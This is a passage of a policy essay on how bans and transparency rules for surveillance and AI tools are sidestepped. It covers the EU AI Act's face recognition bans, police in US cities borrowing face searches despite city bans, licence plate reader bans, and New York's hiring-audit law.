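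The Act also doesn't stop police from preparing for live face recognition. In one of the Commission's examples, a city installs cameras capable of face recognition near places of worship, doctors' offices and bars popular with gay people. The installation is lawful, and the Act prohibits only certain uses of the cameras. Since the same camera can be used for both live and retrospective matching, a regulator would have to check when the searches were run to know which kind the police had done.

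Limiting the ban on live face recognition to "law enforcement" creates another way to escape it. The ban applies if police entrust a shopping mall with using the technology to find shoplifters, but not if the mall does so on its own initiative. The Commission says that a private body acts on behalf of the police only when they instruct it on all major aspects and supervise it. A looser arrangement, such as the one New Orleans police had with a private camera network, might therefore fall outside the ban.

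Unlike the Commission, EDRi considers that the Act already prohibits face recognition in public by private companies and by public bodies other than the police. The disagreement matters less because the Commission accepts that data protection law often forbids such uses. It cites a Dutch supermarket that was not allowed to scan for shoplifters, and a French court that rejected face recognition at the gates of two schools. But a breach of data protection law is a different offence from a breach of Article 5, with different authorities and penalties.

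### Hungary and the Pride marches

Hungary soon tested these distinctions in practice. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law that allowed police to ban Pride marches, fine attendees up to 200,000 forints (about €500), and identify them by face recognition. The law makes attendance an *infraction*, a petty offence ranked below a crime in Hungarian law. Police use still images rather than live video, and send them to a state forensic institute, which compares them with official photographs.

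A government could use each feature to argue that point (h) does not apply. The Act defines law enforcement mainly in terms of criminal offences, so the government could say that pursuing an infraction is not law enforcement. It could also say that comparing still images is delayed rather than real-time matching.

The argument from the label is the weaker of the two. In its guidelines, the European Commission places minor administrative offences outside the crime prediction ban, but adds that "criminal offence" has its own meaning in EU law, so a country's classification isn't conclusive. Courts also look at the nature of the offence, including whether the rule aims to punish and deter, and at the severity of the penalty. A fine for attending a march is surely meant to punish and deter, even if €500 is not a severe penalty.

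Treating attendance as a crime would not make live identification lawful either, because the exception for suspects covers only listed serious offences with a maximum prison sentence of at least four years. If the matching were live, no exception would cover it, so the government could avoid the ban only if its label were accepted.

Whether using still images avoids the prohibition depends on timing. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and its European partners argued in 2025 that the law violated the AI Act because police could obtain matches quickly enough to count as real-time. The Commission's rule of thumb supports that argument if an officer sends a photograph to the institute during the march and receives a name while the marcher is still there, but not if the institute runs the search the next day.

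The European Commission's guidelines, published six weeks before the Hungarian law passed, include an example uncomfortably close to this second case. Police want to identify a political protester who organised a march without notifying the city, which is a crime in their country. They compare images from street cameras with photographs on social media. The Commission says the AI Act doesn't prohibit this because the matching is retrospective.

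However, the Commission doubts that such a search would comply with data protection law. The example comes from *Glukhin v Russia*, in which the European Court of Human Rights held that using face recognition against a peaceful protester was disproportionate and unnecessary in a democratic society. Hungarian marchers might therefore win under human rights or data protection law even if Article 5 didn't help them.

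The rule against untargeted searches, when it applies, may not help marchers much either, because it requires a search to be linked to a crime. If attending the march is itself the offence, and marchers persuade a court that this infraction is really a crime, police could then claim such a link for every face in the crowd.

The Commission responded in 2025 that it was examining the law. Budapest Pride went ahead that June despite a police ban and drew a very large crowd. The police later said they would not penalise people for attending, which removed the most obvious occasion for a court to decide what "real-time" means. The Hungarian parliament elected in April 2026 can repeal the law, but repeal would leave that question open for the next government that wants to identify people in a crowd.

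### Enforcement and the first review

A company that breaks one of the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller firms, whichever is lower). Each member state decides whether its own public bodies can be fined. This seriously weakens the ban on live identification, which applies mostly to police forces.

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) states that the rules for enforcing the prohibitions apply only from 2 August 2026, although the Commission's guidelines had said that the chapters on enforcement and penalties would apply from 2 August 2025. The report adds that in May 2026 member states were still designating the authorities responsible. Any claim that a fine was imposed under Article 5 before 2 August 2026 is therefore doubtful.

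From February 2025, before regulators had their powers, people affected by a prohibited practice could ask a national court for an injunction. As of early December 2026, regulators have had those powers for only four months, which is too short for a disputed fine to have reached the Court of Justice. The Commission's non-binding examples therefore remain the most detailed official guide to how to interpret the bans.

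The May 2026 report was the Commission's first annual review of whether the list of bans needs changing. It set two conditions for a new prohibition. The practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights without already being on the list, and other EU laws must not fully cover it. Even if both conditions are met, the Commission can't add the practice on its own, because changing the bans in Article 5 requires full legislation by Parliament and the member states' governments. The Commission can use a simpler procedure to change the list of high-risk uses within existing areas.

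At a meeting in May 2025, most of the member states present saw no need to change the list of prohibited practices, and nine sent written statements agreeing. Their main reason was that the bans had applied for only about three months and nobody had much experience of them. One country suggested prohibiting AI systems that create or spread malware, but the Commission thought other laws already covered the danger.

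The public consultation is limited evidence of similar satisfaction with the list of bans. Slightly more than 10% of the 547 responses proposed new bans, but the European Commission counted everyone who didn't answer the question as satisfied, so the figure does not establish how many people had considered the list. Several respondents wanted to extend the ban on emotion recognition to migration, where it is currently a high-risk use. The Commission found no evidence that the high-risk duties were inadequate there, but those duties had not started, so there could hardly have been any.

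Its third source was an AI incident database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Staff screened 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, and about 30% deserved closer study. Roughly two thirds of those, some 750 incidents, were potentially prohibited or similar enough to a prohibited practice to need checking.

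Those 750 incidents can't be taken as a count of violations. The database is run by AI, draws mostly on news stories and gives only brief summaries, and many of the incidents happened outside Europe. For some of them, the Commission couldn't tell whether a ban applied. It identified one potential gap, on sexual imagery, that needed further analysis, and the July amendment addressed it.

The review also wasn't designed to detect relabelling. A news summary may show that a company used AI to monitor its staff, but it is unlikely to show that a supplier renamed "emotion" as "engagement" or that a police force waited until a crowd had dispersed. To find such cases, inspectors would have to read instructions for use and search logs. National authorities gained the power to do this only after the review had finished.

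### Whether narrow words help or hurt

Narrow wording makes a ban easier to enforce. A company that could be fined 7% of its turnover needs to know in advance what is illegal, and a court will be reluctant to impose a fine that large under a vague phrase. An inspector can check whether a camera faces the cashiers or the customers much more easily than she can measure "significant harm". Narrow wording also spares useful tools, such as alarms that detect a tired driver. San Francisco's broader ban covered city employees' phones, so the city had to amend it within months.

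The opposing argument is that a clear prohibition shows companies exactly how to stay just outside it. Whether a change made for that purpose counts as evasion depends on how much of the original harm remains. A call centre that switches from monitoring its employees' emotions to monitoring its customers' has made an important change, because the ban exists to address employers' power over their staff, and a customer can usually hang up without losing her income.

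The Act's preamble gives several reasons for restricting live identification, including that it may discourage people from assembling and that it leaves little opportunity to check a match before police act on it. Delaying the matching by six hours addresses the second problem but does little about the first. Someone who fears being on a list of marchers has almost as much reason to stay at home if police compile the list that evening. Similarly, sorting people by skin colour instead of race leaves most of the danger in place.

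If courts follow the Commission, relabelling should mostly fail. Calling anger an "attitude", collecting faces in stages, adding a meaningless fact to a profile or building in a short delay would leave the practice illegal. Small but real changes are more likely to avoid the bans, such as waiting until people have gone home before matching their faces, or having a mall run the cameras without police instructions. Reading the Act's existing wording more strictly would do little to prevent this, because the Act deliberately treats delayed matching and private use as separate categories.

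Legislators could close the gap by banning the identification of peaceful demonstrators regardless of when the match is made or who runs the software. That would be closer to the general purpose criterion, but it would raise the problem of mixed purposes, because police who search a recording for one violent person may have to scan the faces of thousands of peaceful people. Legislators would have to decide whether to allow such searches and what police must delete afterwards.

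Article 5 allows member states to adopt stricter laws on remote biometric identification, and EDRi encourages campaigners to seek national bans on police use of both live and delayed identification. This works best where the government already agrees that marchers should remain anonymous. A government that passes a law to identify them, as Hungary's did in 2025, is the least likely to adopt stricter rules.

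## Whether city bans hold when police can borrow facial recognition

A city's ban on facial recognition applies only to the city's own staff. The police in the next town, a state intelligence office or the owner of a private camera network may still use the software, and any of them can run a search if a city detective asks for one.

Some people saw early on that city bans might not stop police from using facial recognition. When Pittsburgh passed its ban in 2020, city council member Ricky Burgess called it "window dressing" because the city's police were already using the technology through the state of Pennsylvania. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition Despite Bans* (2021) examined 17 of the new bans and made a similar point. Burgess's remark comes from MacMillan (2024), a Washington Post investigation that is also the main source on how officers in San Francisco and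 Austin got round their cities' bans.

### Asking another police force

San Francisco's police are known to have asked outside agencies for five face searches, all in 2020 and 2021. Two officers sent pictures of robbery, assault and stabbing suspects to a *fusion centre*, an office where several law enforcement agencies share information. One of them also asked the police in neighbouring Daly City about a stabbing. None of the searches produced a match. A police spokesman said the requests broke the ordinance and that the department hadn't authorised them. The city imposed no penalty.

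These requests became public because San Francisco makes its police list their use of surveillance technology in an annual report. The disclosure rule exposed breaches of the ban, but the police write the report themselves and can leave out whatever they don't know or don't admit. Chesa Boudin, a former district attorney, told MacMillan that unrequested searches of police bulletins, like the one EFF described, were a common workaround because the department could deny having asked. The spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". In the best-known case, from 2020, the police said they hadn't requested the search and had identified the suspect by other means.

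Mike Sena, who runs the fusion centre that supplied the 2020 lead, said his analysts always pass on a lead when they get a match. A city that forbids its officers to request searches still can't stop another agency, even a distant one, from sending them matches. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, the FBI published photographs of rioters, and Miami's police assigned two detectives to run the faces through Clearview AI's software, The Markup reports.

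Austin's council tried to prevent such borrowing with a 2020 resolution that forbids city employees to use facial recognition or "information obtained" from it, unless the city manager approves an exception for an imminent threat. Yet Austin's police borrowed facial recognition more often than San Francisco's did. Between May 2022 and January 2024, they emailed the police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away, at least six times to ask for face searches. In at least seven other cases, Leander police sent results without a clear request. One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and Austin detectives told one another that he could help.

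Some of the searches worked. After one, an Austin officer replied to a set of pictures, "That's him! Thank you very much," and prosecutors later charged the man with aggravated assault. Another search pointed to a 20-year-old man as a suspect in an armed robbery. He says he is innocent and asked why the police don't have to follow the law when everyone else does. Prosecutors say he has the same hand tattoo as the robber and owns the same clothes.

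MacMillan learned of the Austin searches through public records requests and from people who shared documents anonymously. According to Biometric Update, a police spokeswoman said that neither the department nor the city had authorised the searches, and the city said it had been unaware of the complaint. Clearview forbids police customers to share their access, and in 2023 it announced limits on exporting results, but the Leander officer could still paste pictures into an email.

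Austin's ban was worded about as strictly as possible, so better wording is unlikely to solve the problem. The city had no way of finding out when its police borrowed facial recognition. Investigators rarely mention face searches in their reports, and because they treat a match as a lead rather than evidence, prosecutors in most places don't have to tell the defendant about it. As a result, defendants, who have the most reason to complain, usually don't know about the search.

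### A private camera network in New Orleans

New Orleans banned police facial recognition in 2020, but in 2022 it began allowing limited use, subject to review and disclosure. Detectives may look for a match to a specific suspect in a violent crime, but may not use the technology as a general "surveillance tool". They must send a still picture to a state fusion centre in Baton Rouge, which returns a match only if at least two trained examiners agree on it. The police must report the searches to the city council.

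Meanwhile Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, was building his own system. His nonprofit, Project NOLA, has access to about 5,000 cameras, mostly on private buildings whose owners volunteer to host them. In early 2023, after an $87,000 bequest, he began adding cameras that recognise faces, though he has also given the date as 2022. According to The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025), more than 200 cameras could do this by 2025. The software compared every passing face with a watch list. When it found a match, it sent the person's name and location to an app on officers' phones, and the officers went to make the arrest.

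Project NOLA says its face recognition cameras played a part in at least 34 arrests. Nobody can check that number because neither the city nor the group publishes a full list, and a police sergeant said the group's founder, Bryan Lagarde, sometimes overstates his technology's role. The Washington Post used police records, court records and the group's own posts to confirm dozens of these arrests, including those of at least four people charged only with nonviolent crimes. The lawful route through Baton Rouge had helped in one case that led to an arrest since October 2022. Investigators had complained that it was slow and often found nothing.

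The police left all of the Project NOLA cases out of the reports they had to give the council, and most of their reports on the arrests didn't mention face recognition either. This is awkward for supporters of disclosure as well as supporters of bans, because the city had allowed some use of the technology in return for reports, and the police used a forbidden version without reporting it.

The city's chief prosecutor, Jason Williams, argued that officers hadn't broken the ordinance. A call from Lagarde, he said, was no different from a call by a resident who looks out of her window and sees a crime. That comparison might hold if Lagarde had always acted unprompted. But in one 2024 case a detective sent him pictures of a man who had snatched a phone and asked for help in finding him. Lagarde first searched by clothing to find better footage of the man's face, then used face recognition to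 suggest a name. Once the police had a warrant, he put the man on the watch list, and a few days later the cameras spotted him in the French Quarter. The police report credited Lagarde with helping but didn't say how. (A police sergeant maintained that the detective had asked only for videos.)

In February 2025 the Post began requesting public records about the alerts. In early April the police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, suspended them after one of her captains raised the matter in a review. The timing suggests that the requests may have helped, though it doesn't prove it. The suspension was also narrow. The cameras went on alerting Project NOLA's staff, who could still telephone, text or email an officer, and in December Lagarde was still sending the police what he called "unsolicited" tips, according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should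 control them?*

In November 2025, seven months after the suspension, officers were still sending Lagarde photographs so that he could locate suspects, according to emails that Matthew Wollenweber, a privacy researcher, obtained through records requests. In one, Lagarde told a detective that he had reactivated her account. Stanley (2026) describes the emails in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, an article for the ACLU.

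Wollenweber filed a complaint against the officers, which the department dismissed on the ground that sending the photographs wasn't a "use" of facial recognition. That definition evades the ban, since the detective gets the same result when someone else runs the search. A rule that covered more than "use" would make the department's argument harder. San Francisco's ban, for example, also covers obtaining information from face recognition, which is what an officer who sends off a photograph is trying to do. Stanley presumes that the practice continued into 2026, but Wollenweber has received no records from after November.

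Police who borrow facial recognition from a private group also lose safeguards that would apply if they borrowed it from another police force. The chief public defender in New Orleans points out that Lagarde doesn't have to hand over information about his matches, even when it could be important evidence at a trial. Wollenweber says that nobody audits the watch list and that staff have added people they found on an arrested person's social media. Lagarde replies that his system is more accountable than a government's because any host who loses faith in it can unplug the camera. He told Michigan Public that he asks police for a case number with every request and plans a website showing how many requests each agency makes. If he publishes those figures, the public will learn more about police use from him than it did from the compulsory reports.

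The council has neither approved the arrangement nor clearly forbidden it. A member proposed an ordinance that would have let the police work with outside facial recognition suppliers, subject to rules and reports, but it didn't advance. Kirkpatrick would prefer a city-run system that couldn't be used to identify people at protests. That idea has also stalled, partly because opponents fear that federal immigration officers would take over the system. The council still relies on reporting rules for other tools. In August 2026 it unanimously required quarterly public reports on police drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026).

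### Following the clothes instead of the face

Lagarde's search by clothing points to a third way around a ban, which is for police to track a person by something other than the face. The best-known product for this is Track, from the video company Veritone. A user picks attributes such as body size, gender, hair, shoes and bags, and the software searches hours of recorded video for people who match. It can then assemble a timeline of one person's movements across several cameras.

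Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, told MIT Technology Review that Track was meant to help identify criminals "if we're not allowed to track people's faces" (*How a new type of AI is helping police*, 2025). By May 2025, Track had 400 customers, including police departments and universities, and federal prosecutors had been using it since August 2024. It worked only on recordings at the time, but Steelberg said it would work on live video in less than a year.

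The company revealed Track itself by demonstrating it to a journalist, and the ACLU learned of it from MIT Technology Review. Finding out who uses it is harder. Steelberg wouldn't name the court cases that involve it, and the magazine couldn't establish whether any police force had adopted it in a place that bans face recognition. Track shows that police could substitute another trait, but it isn't yet evidence that they have done so to escape a ban.

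Whether a ban covers Veritone's Track depends on how the ban defines the prohibited technology. San Francisco's definition covers identification from the face, so it seems not to include a search for a tall man in a red coat, although the city's approval procedure for surveillance technology might apply. Oakland's definition also covers the body, so it might include a search by body size, but probably not one by shoes. Biometric Update's *Veritone Track updated to include AI-assisted vehicle tracking at scale* reports that Veritone maintains Track uses no biometrics. Nathan Wessler, a lawyer at the ACLU, counters that tracking someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter is "pretty equivalent to face recognition", because that person's profile is much the same every day.

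He is right that police can follow people this way, but a timeline of where a red coat appeared doesn't include the wearer's name. To get the name, police need a face, a witness or a bank card. A marcher can also escape a clothing search, but not a face search, by changing her coat. Clothing search is therefore a weaker substitute, at least when police use it alone. In the stolen phone case, the combination mattered because the clothing search produced the picture that made the face search possible.

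### Repeals, and new bans on plate readers

Some governments have loosened their bans openly. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition unless the legislature specifically allowed it, and a year later the legislature allowed it under set conditions. New Orleans took a similar course. Both moved from something close to a ban towards permission with safeguards. In 2025, Virginia was still one of four states that forbade live identification, according to a trade group's list in The Washington Post.

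San Francisco's facial recognition ban survived Proposition E, the March 2024 ballot measure that loosened the approval procedure for police surveillance tools. *Police Circumvent FRT Bans by Asking Neighbors for Help* (Kennedy, 2024) mistakenly lists facial recognition among the tools that the measure freed for police use. 48 Hills' *What happened to SF’s privacy culture?* (2026) argues that the ban has lost its effect anyway.

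In late 2026 two New England councils voted to ban another technology, cameras that read licence plates. Flock Safety supplies most of these cameras, and its software also recognises a vehicle's colour, make and other features. The New Bedford Light's *Flock furor* reports that New Bedford, Massachusetts, had 20 of them in June and that about 125 police departments could see the data. Two of the city's officers were then fired for allegedly misusing the system, according to CBS News' *2 New Bedford, Massachusetts police officers fired for allegedly misusing Flock cameras*.

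The New Bedford council initially wanted a temporary ban on Flock license plate readers, not a permanent one. Shane Burgo, the councillor who led the effort, said he wanted "tangible" regulation within months (Lennon, 2026, *City Council passes temporary ordinance continuing Flock shutdown*). Mayor Jon Mitchell vetoed the temporary ban and proposed his own rules, which he thought could become a national model. A lawyer for the ACLU disagreed (Bianchi, 2026, *Mitchell puts forth his own license plate reader ordinance*). On 25 November the council overrode the veto by eight votes to three. The cameras had been off since August and the contract had expired, so the vote mainly restricts what the city may buy next.

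How much the New Bedford ordinance restricts depends on whether it names a company or a kind of technology. The Providence Focal's *New Bedford City Council Overrides Mayor's Veto, Bans Flock License Plate Cameras* (2026) describes it as a ban on Flock's cameras, but adds that it would prevent an agreement with "any similar vendor". If the text names only Flock, then on an ordinary reading the city could still buy a rival's plate reader. In an earlier, much broader motion, Burgo asked a committee to consider abolishing all plate readers and "similarly invasive" technologies.

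In July 2026 Cleveland's council voted nine to six to keep about 100 Flock cameras for another six months, according to the radio station WYSU (2026). Signal Cleveland's *Cleveland to keep Flock cameras, pause data center projects* reports that the city would meanwhile invite bids from other plate reader companies. The city also required quarterly reports to the council and a public website on police use, and it cut off the regional fusion centre's access. Cleveland didn't ban anything, but a city that banned Flock by name could likewise switch suppliers and keep the capability. Veritone might bid, since its Track software now follows vehicles too.

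Providence, Rhode Island, avoided the problem by defining the technology by what it does. Its ordinance covers any system that automatically collects, compares or searches licence plates "or other vehicle-location data" for police purposes, according to the text quoted in Ahlquist's *Providence residents debate ALPRs at Council meeting* (2026). It exempts technology used only for tolls, access to car parks or traffic enforcement that state law authorises. The ban would cover another company's camera and, on its face, software that tracks a car by its colour and dents.

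The Providence council gave final approval to a ban on Flock cameras on 3 December 2026, by nine votes to three, according to The Providence Focal's *Providence Residents Divided on Flock Camera Ban as Mayor Smiley Prepares Veto* (2026). The ordinance isn't yet law, and Mayor Brett Smiley has promised to veto it, citing a stabbing in which the cameras helped police find a suspect within hours. Residents had complained about federal immigration officers accessing the data and users sharing their passwords, The Providence Focal's *Providence City Council Bans Flock Cameras* (2026) reports.

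A rule can also deal with borrowing directly. An ordinance text from the Town of Bristol, Rhode Island, would require the police to hold a public hearing and get the council's approval before "acquiring or borrowing" plate readers, whether or not money changes hands, or before agreeing to use anyone else's data. That wording would also cover barter, which a rule limited to purchases might miss. In 2025, Milwaukee's police were considering giving software companies 2.5 million jail booking photographs in return for face search licences worth $24,000, according to The Marshall Project (2025).

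Plate readers are harder to borrow than face recognition. A detective can send a photograph taken anywhere to an agency that has never had a camera in his city, but a plate search finds only cars that passed a plate reader. A neighbouring town's records can show whether a car drove through that town, but not where it went in New Bedford. If a city removes its plate readers, these records are no longer created there, except by privately owned cameras.

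### How much the bans have reduced police use

Many commentators have concluded that the bans are ineffective. SFist's *SFPD Skirting SF’s Facial Recognition Ban* (2024) suggested that San Francisco's "may have been a sham ban anyway". Brian Hofer, who runs a group that monitors police surveillance, thinks the same five requests justify harsher penalties. He told MacMillan that the police weren't taking the ban seriously and had repeatedly violated it.

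The ban may nevertheless have eliminated most of Austin's use of facial recognition. Austin's 13 known results over 20 months come to fewer than one a month. Police in New York, which has no ban, made about 45 arrests a month with the technology's help, based on the Georgetown count of nearly 3,000. Austin has roughly an eighth of New York's population, so at New York's rate its police would make five or six such arrests a month, and would run more searches than that, since many searches don't lead to an arrest. The comparison is rough because the two cities differ in crime and police habits.

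A bigger weakness is that Austin's count of 13 searches is a minimum. It comes mainly from correspondence with one suburb, and Austin detectives may have asked others for help or made requests by telephone. San Francisco's five are the requests its own police department reported. If officers hid nine searches for every one that came to light, Austin's total would be 130, or between six and seven a month, and the apparent effect of the ban would mostly disappear.

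The New Orleans case suggests that convenience makes a large difference. An Austin detective had to find a willing colleague, send an email that a journalist could later obtain, and wait. In New Orleans, officers received alerts on their phones without asking for them, and dozens of arrests followed. If convenience explains the gap, a ban may work reasonably well while each borrowed search takes effort and leaves a record, but fail once someone outside the city offers the results as a service. This is a guess based on three cities, and New Orleans no longer had a full ban when the alerts began.

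If face search systems logged each query and the agency that wanted it, an auditor could count the searches run for officers of a city with a ban. San Francisco has done something similar for licence plates. *San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries* (Zhou, 2026) reports that city police carried out a routine audit in May 2026 and found that the regional fusion centre, which had also supplied the face recognition lead in 2020, had run 299 searches of the city's plate data over about a year on behalf of federal or out-of-state agencies. The department ended the centre's access.

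To judge a ban's effect, researchers need counts of face searches from before the ban as well as after it. If a department ran 200 searches a year before its ban and other agencies now run ten a year for it, its use has fallen by 95%. If they now run 190, nearly all the searches have moved to other agencies. Researchers would also need the same figures from similar cities without bans, because police use may have risen or fallen everywhere over the period. They would also have to allow for the possibility that the cities most willing to pass a ban were those whose police hardly used the technology.

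The number of facial recognition searches is a better measure of whether a ban holds than the number of wrongful arrests. Journalists knew of only eight wrongful arrests linked to the technology nationwide by May 2025, too few to show a difference between a city with a ban and one without. The lending agencies and their software suppliers are best placed to provide search counts, but Leander's police declined to comment on the searches they ran for Austin, and Clearview didn't respond to the Post's questions.

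## Whether disclosure changes what organisations do

Supporters of disclosure expect organisations to improve or give up a practice they have to describe. New York City's law on hiring software is a good test of this, because outsiders have checked how both employers and officials behaved under it. The law took effect in July 2023 and, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), was the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

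### What New York employers must audit and post

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* regulates *automated employment decision tools*, software that scores, classifies or recommends people for a job or promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and they must post a summary of the results on their websites. At least ten business days before using the tool, they must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will be used and which characteristics it assesses. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but Wright and colleagues point out that the employer doesn't have to agree unless another law requires it.

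The auditor mainly calculates *impact ratios*. An impact ratio is the share of a group that the tool selects, divided by the share for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 40 of 100 Hispanic women and 50 of 100 white men, and white men are the group it selects most often, the ratio for Hispanic women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators conventionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination that deserves investigation. The auditor must calculate ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them, but not for age or disability.

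Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can publish that figure and keep using the tool, although someone might sue the employer under other discrimination laws. New York City's rules include a worked example of an audit with 2,571 applicants, in which the lowest ratio is 0.789, for Native American women. Only 17 applicants are in that group, and an auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so the published summary could show every ratio above 0.8.

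The law also covers only software that an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

New York's law applies to a company that chooses whom to interview by giving a software score 40% of the weight, a recruiter's reading of the CV 30% and a written test 30%, because the score counts for more than either of the others. If the company changes the weights to 33%, 34% and 33%, the law no longer applies, although the same software is judging the same applicants and has nearly as much influence. Many recruiters probably never write down any weights, so their employers can describe the process however it suits them. An employer that decides the law doesn't apply doesn't have to document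 that decision or register the software, unlike providers that exempt their own systems under the EU AI Act.

Changing the weights isn't always evasion. A company that responds to the law by having a person read every application properly has reduced the software's power over applicants, which is arguably what the council wanted. Cutting the software's weight from 40% to 33% achieves very little, but people outside the company can't tell the two responses apart.

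### What students and state auditors found

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, as a job seeker might. After verifying the results and writing to the companies, the researchers had found 18 employers with a posted audit and 13 with a notice, including 11 with both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

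The 95% of employers with no posted audit did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use hiring software at all, and others may have decided that theirs falls outside the definition. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders find no audit and can't tell whether the employer had to post one. Of the 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. The sample also leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the students couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

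One company told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but, to comply, did not use them when hiring for New York jobs. This is the clearest change of conduct in the study. Such changes are hard to count, because a student visiting that company's website would have recorded only a missing audit.

The audits that employers posted were suspiciously good, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below 0.8, though the software in the posted audits may really be fairer. Some of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Another employer posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, removed it before the students began their search, and didn't answer when the researchers asked about it.

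These employers may have had a good legal reason for not publishing their results. A rejected applicant could use a published ratio of 0.7 as evidence in a discrimination case, and Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may advise companies to risk the city's fine instead. If so, the disclosure rule is least effective for the tools that most need attention.

The law's effect on job seekers was also weak. The students had up to 30 minutes for each employer and often found nothing after clicking through 17 or more pages. The audits they did find were usually tables with little explanation. Few New York applicants are likely to see an impact ratio the way diners see a hygiene grade in a restaurant window, and those who do may still apply because they need work.

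In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law, over the law's first two years. The Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. In one call, hotline staff suggested complaining to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

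The department examined 32 companies' audits and found one problem. State auditors later examined the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about whether some of the companies' auditors were independent. All 32 had published an audit, so these numbers don't cover employers that published none.

The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is true but not very reassuring, since null compliance makes such evidence almost impossible to collect without looking inside companies. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full, Timko and Schmidt report, but it declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about. (Timko and Schmidt's employer sells bias audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.)

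### What it costs to ignore the law

An employer that cares only about money would compare the price of an audit with the fine for skipping it multiplied by the chance of being caught. Under New York City's law, the fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

For one tool used every day of the year, the highest total penalty is $546,500, which is $500 for the first day and $1,500 for each of the other 364. Wright and colleagues give $547,500, which applies the higher rate to the first day too. The lowest total is about $182,000. Missing notices are separate violations, so an employer with many applicants could owe more.

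The law doesn't set the price of an audit, so the table below uses an illustrative figure of $20,000. It shows how likely detection would have to be for the audit to be the cheaper choice.

| Unlawful use that the city proves | Total fine | Chance of being caught at which a $20,000 audit pays for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $14,500 to $44,000 | 45% at the highest rate, never at the lowest |
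| 365 days | $182,000 to $546,500 | 4% at the highest rate, 11% at the lowest |

Nobody has measured the chance of being caught for an employer that posts nothing, but the Comptroller's figures can be used for a rough estimate. If one applicant complains by telephone, the complaint has a 25% chance of reaching the department. If the department then notices violations as rarely as it did among the 32 companies, where it found one problem for every 17 that state auditors found, the overall chance is 0.25 × 1/17, or about 1.5%. Multiplied by the highest fine for a full year, that gives an expected cost of about $8,000, well below the assumed price of the audit. If applicants complain about only one such employer in ten, the expected cost falls to about $800.

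This estimate could be wrong in either direction. A missing audit is easier to notice than a faulty one, and several complaints are more likely to get through than one. But the department would first have to show that the law covers the employer's tool, and it might not fine the employer for the whole year. Complying also carries a risk that the estimate leaves out, because a published audit could lead to a lawsuit that costs far more than the fines.

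Some employers comply with a law that might not apply to them, possibly out of caution. One posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its software wasn't covered.

*Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, warns clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department under its commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff. If the chance of being caught rose to 10%, the expected cost at the highest fine would be nearly $55,000, and paying for an audit would clearly make sense.

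Weak enforcement, which a city can improve, therefore partly explains the law's poor record. But better enforcement would mainly increase the number of published audits. The law would still allow an employer that published a ratio of 0.5 to leave its software unchanged.

### Registers that watchdogs rarely use

A public register could change what government departments do if outsiders read it and complain, or if officials take more care because outsiders might.

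Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Algorithm Registers*, studied the effects of algorithm registers in the Netherlands. She interviewed 27 people from public bodies that fill in the registers and from oversight authorities and campaign groups that might use them, and analysed 33 policy documents. She found that public bodies disclose information selectively and that the watchdogs didn't find the registers useful. But she also found signs of a disciplining effect inside public bodies, which could lead them to use algorithms more responsibly. She concludes that the registers are not yet a meaningful tool for transparency but are "a meaningful box-ticking exercise".

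The disciplining effect matters most here. Interviews are a reasonable way to discover it, but they can't show how large it is. To measure it, a researcher would need to count the algorithms that agencies altered or abandoned when they had to register them, and compare that with the number altered or abandoned at similar agencies without a register.

*Cities confront the challenges of algorithm transparency* (Wray, 2022) reports that Amsterdam's algorithm register had seven entries by December 2022, more than two years after its launch. Douwe Schmidt, the city's data ethicist, said that there were still "a lot of hidden algorithms" and that finding and explaining them took a great deal of staff time. He also said that creating the register had helped convince colleagues to document their algorithms in a standard way. That is a change in conduct, but the evidence for it comes from an official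 defending his own project.

Academic critics quoted by Wray warned that such registers could leave out sensitive systems and become "ethics theatre". Amsterdam's short list did include some systems that could cause harm, such as software for spotting people at risk of poverty and for deciding which suspected illegal holiday rentals to investigate. The Dutch national register is now far longer, but its growth only shows that public bodies are disclosing more. Nieuwenhuizen's watchdogs doubted whether the information was useful to them.

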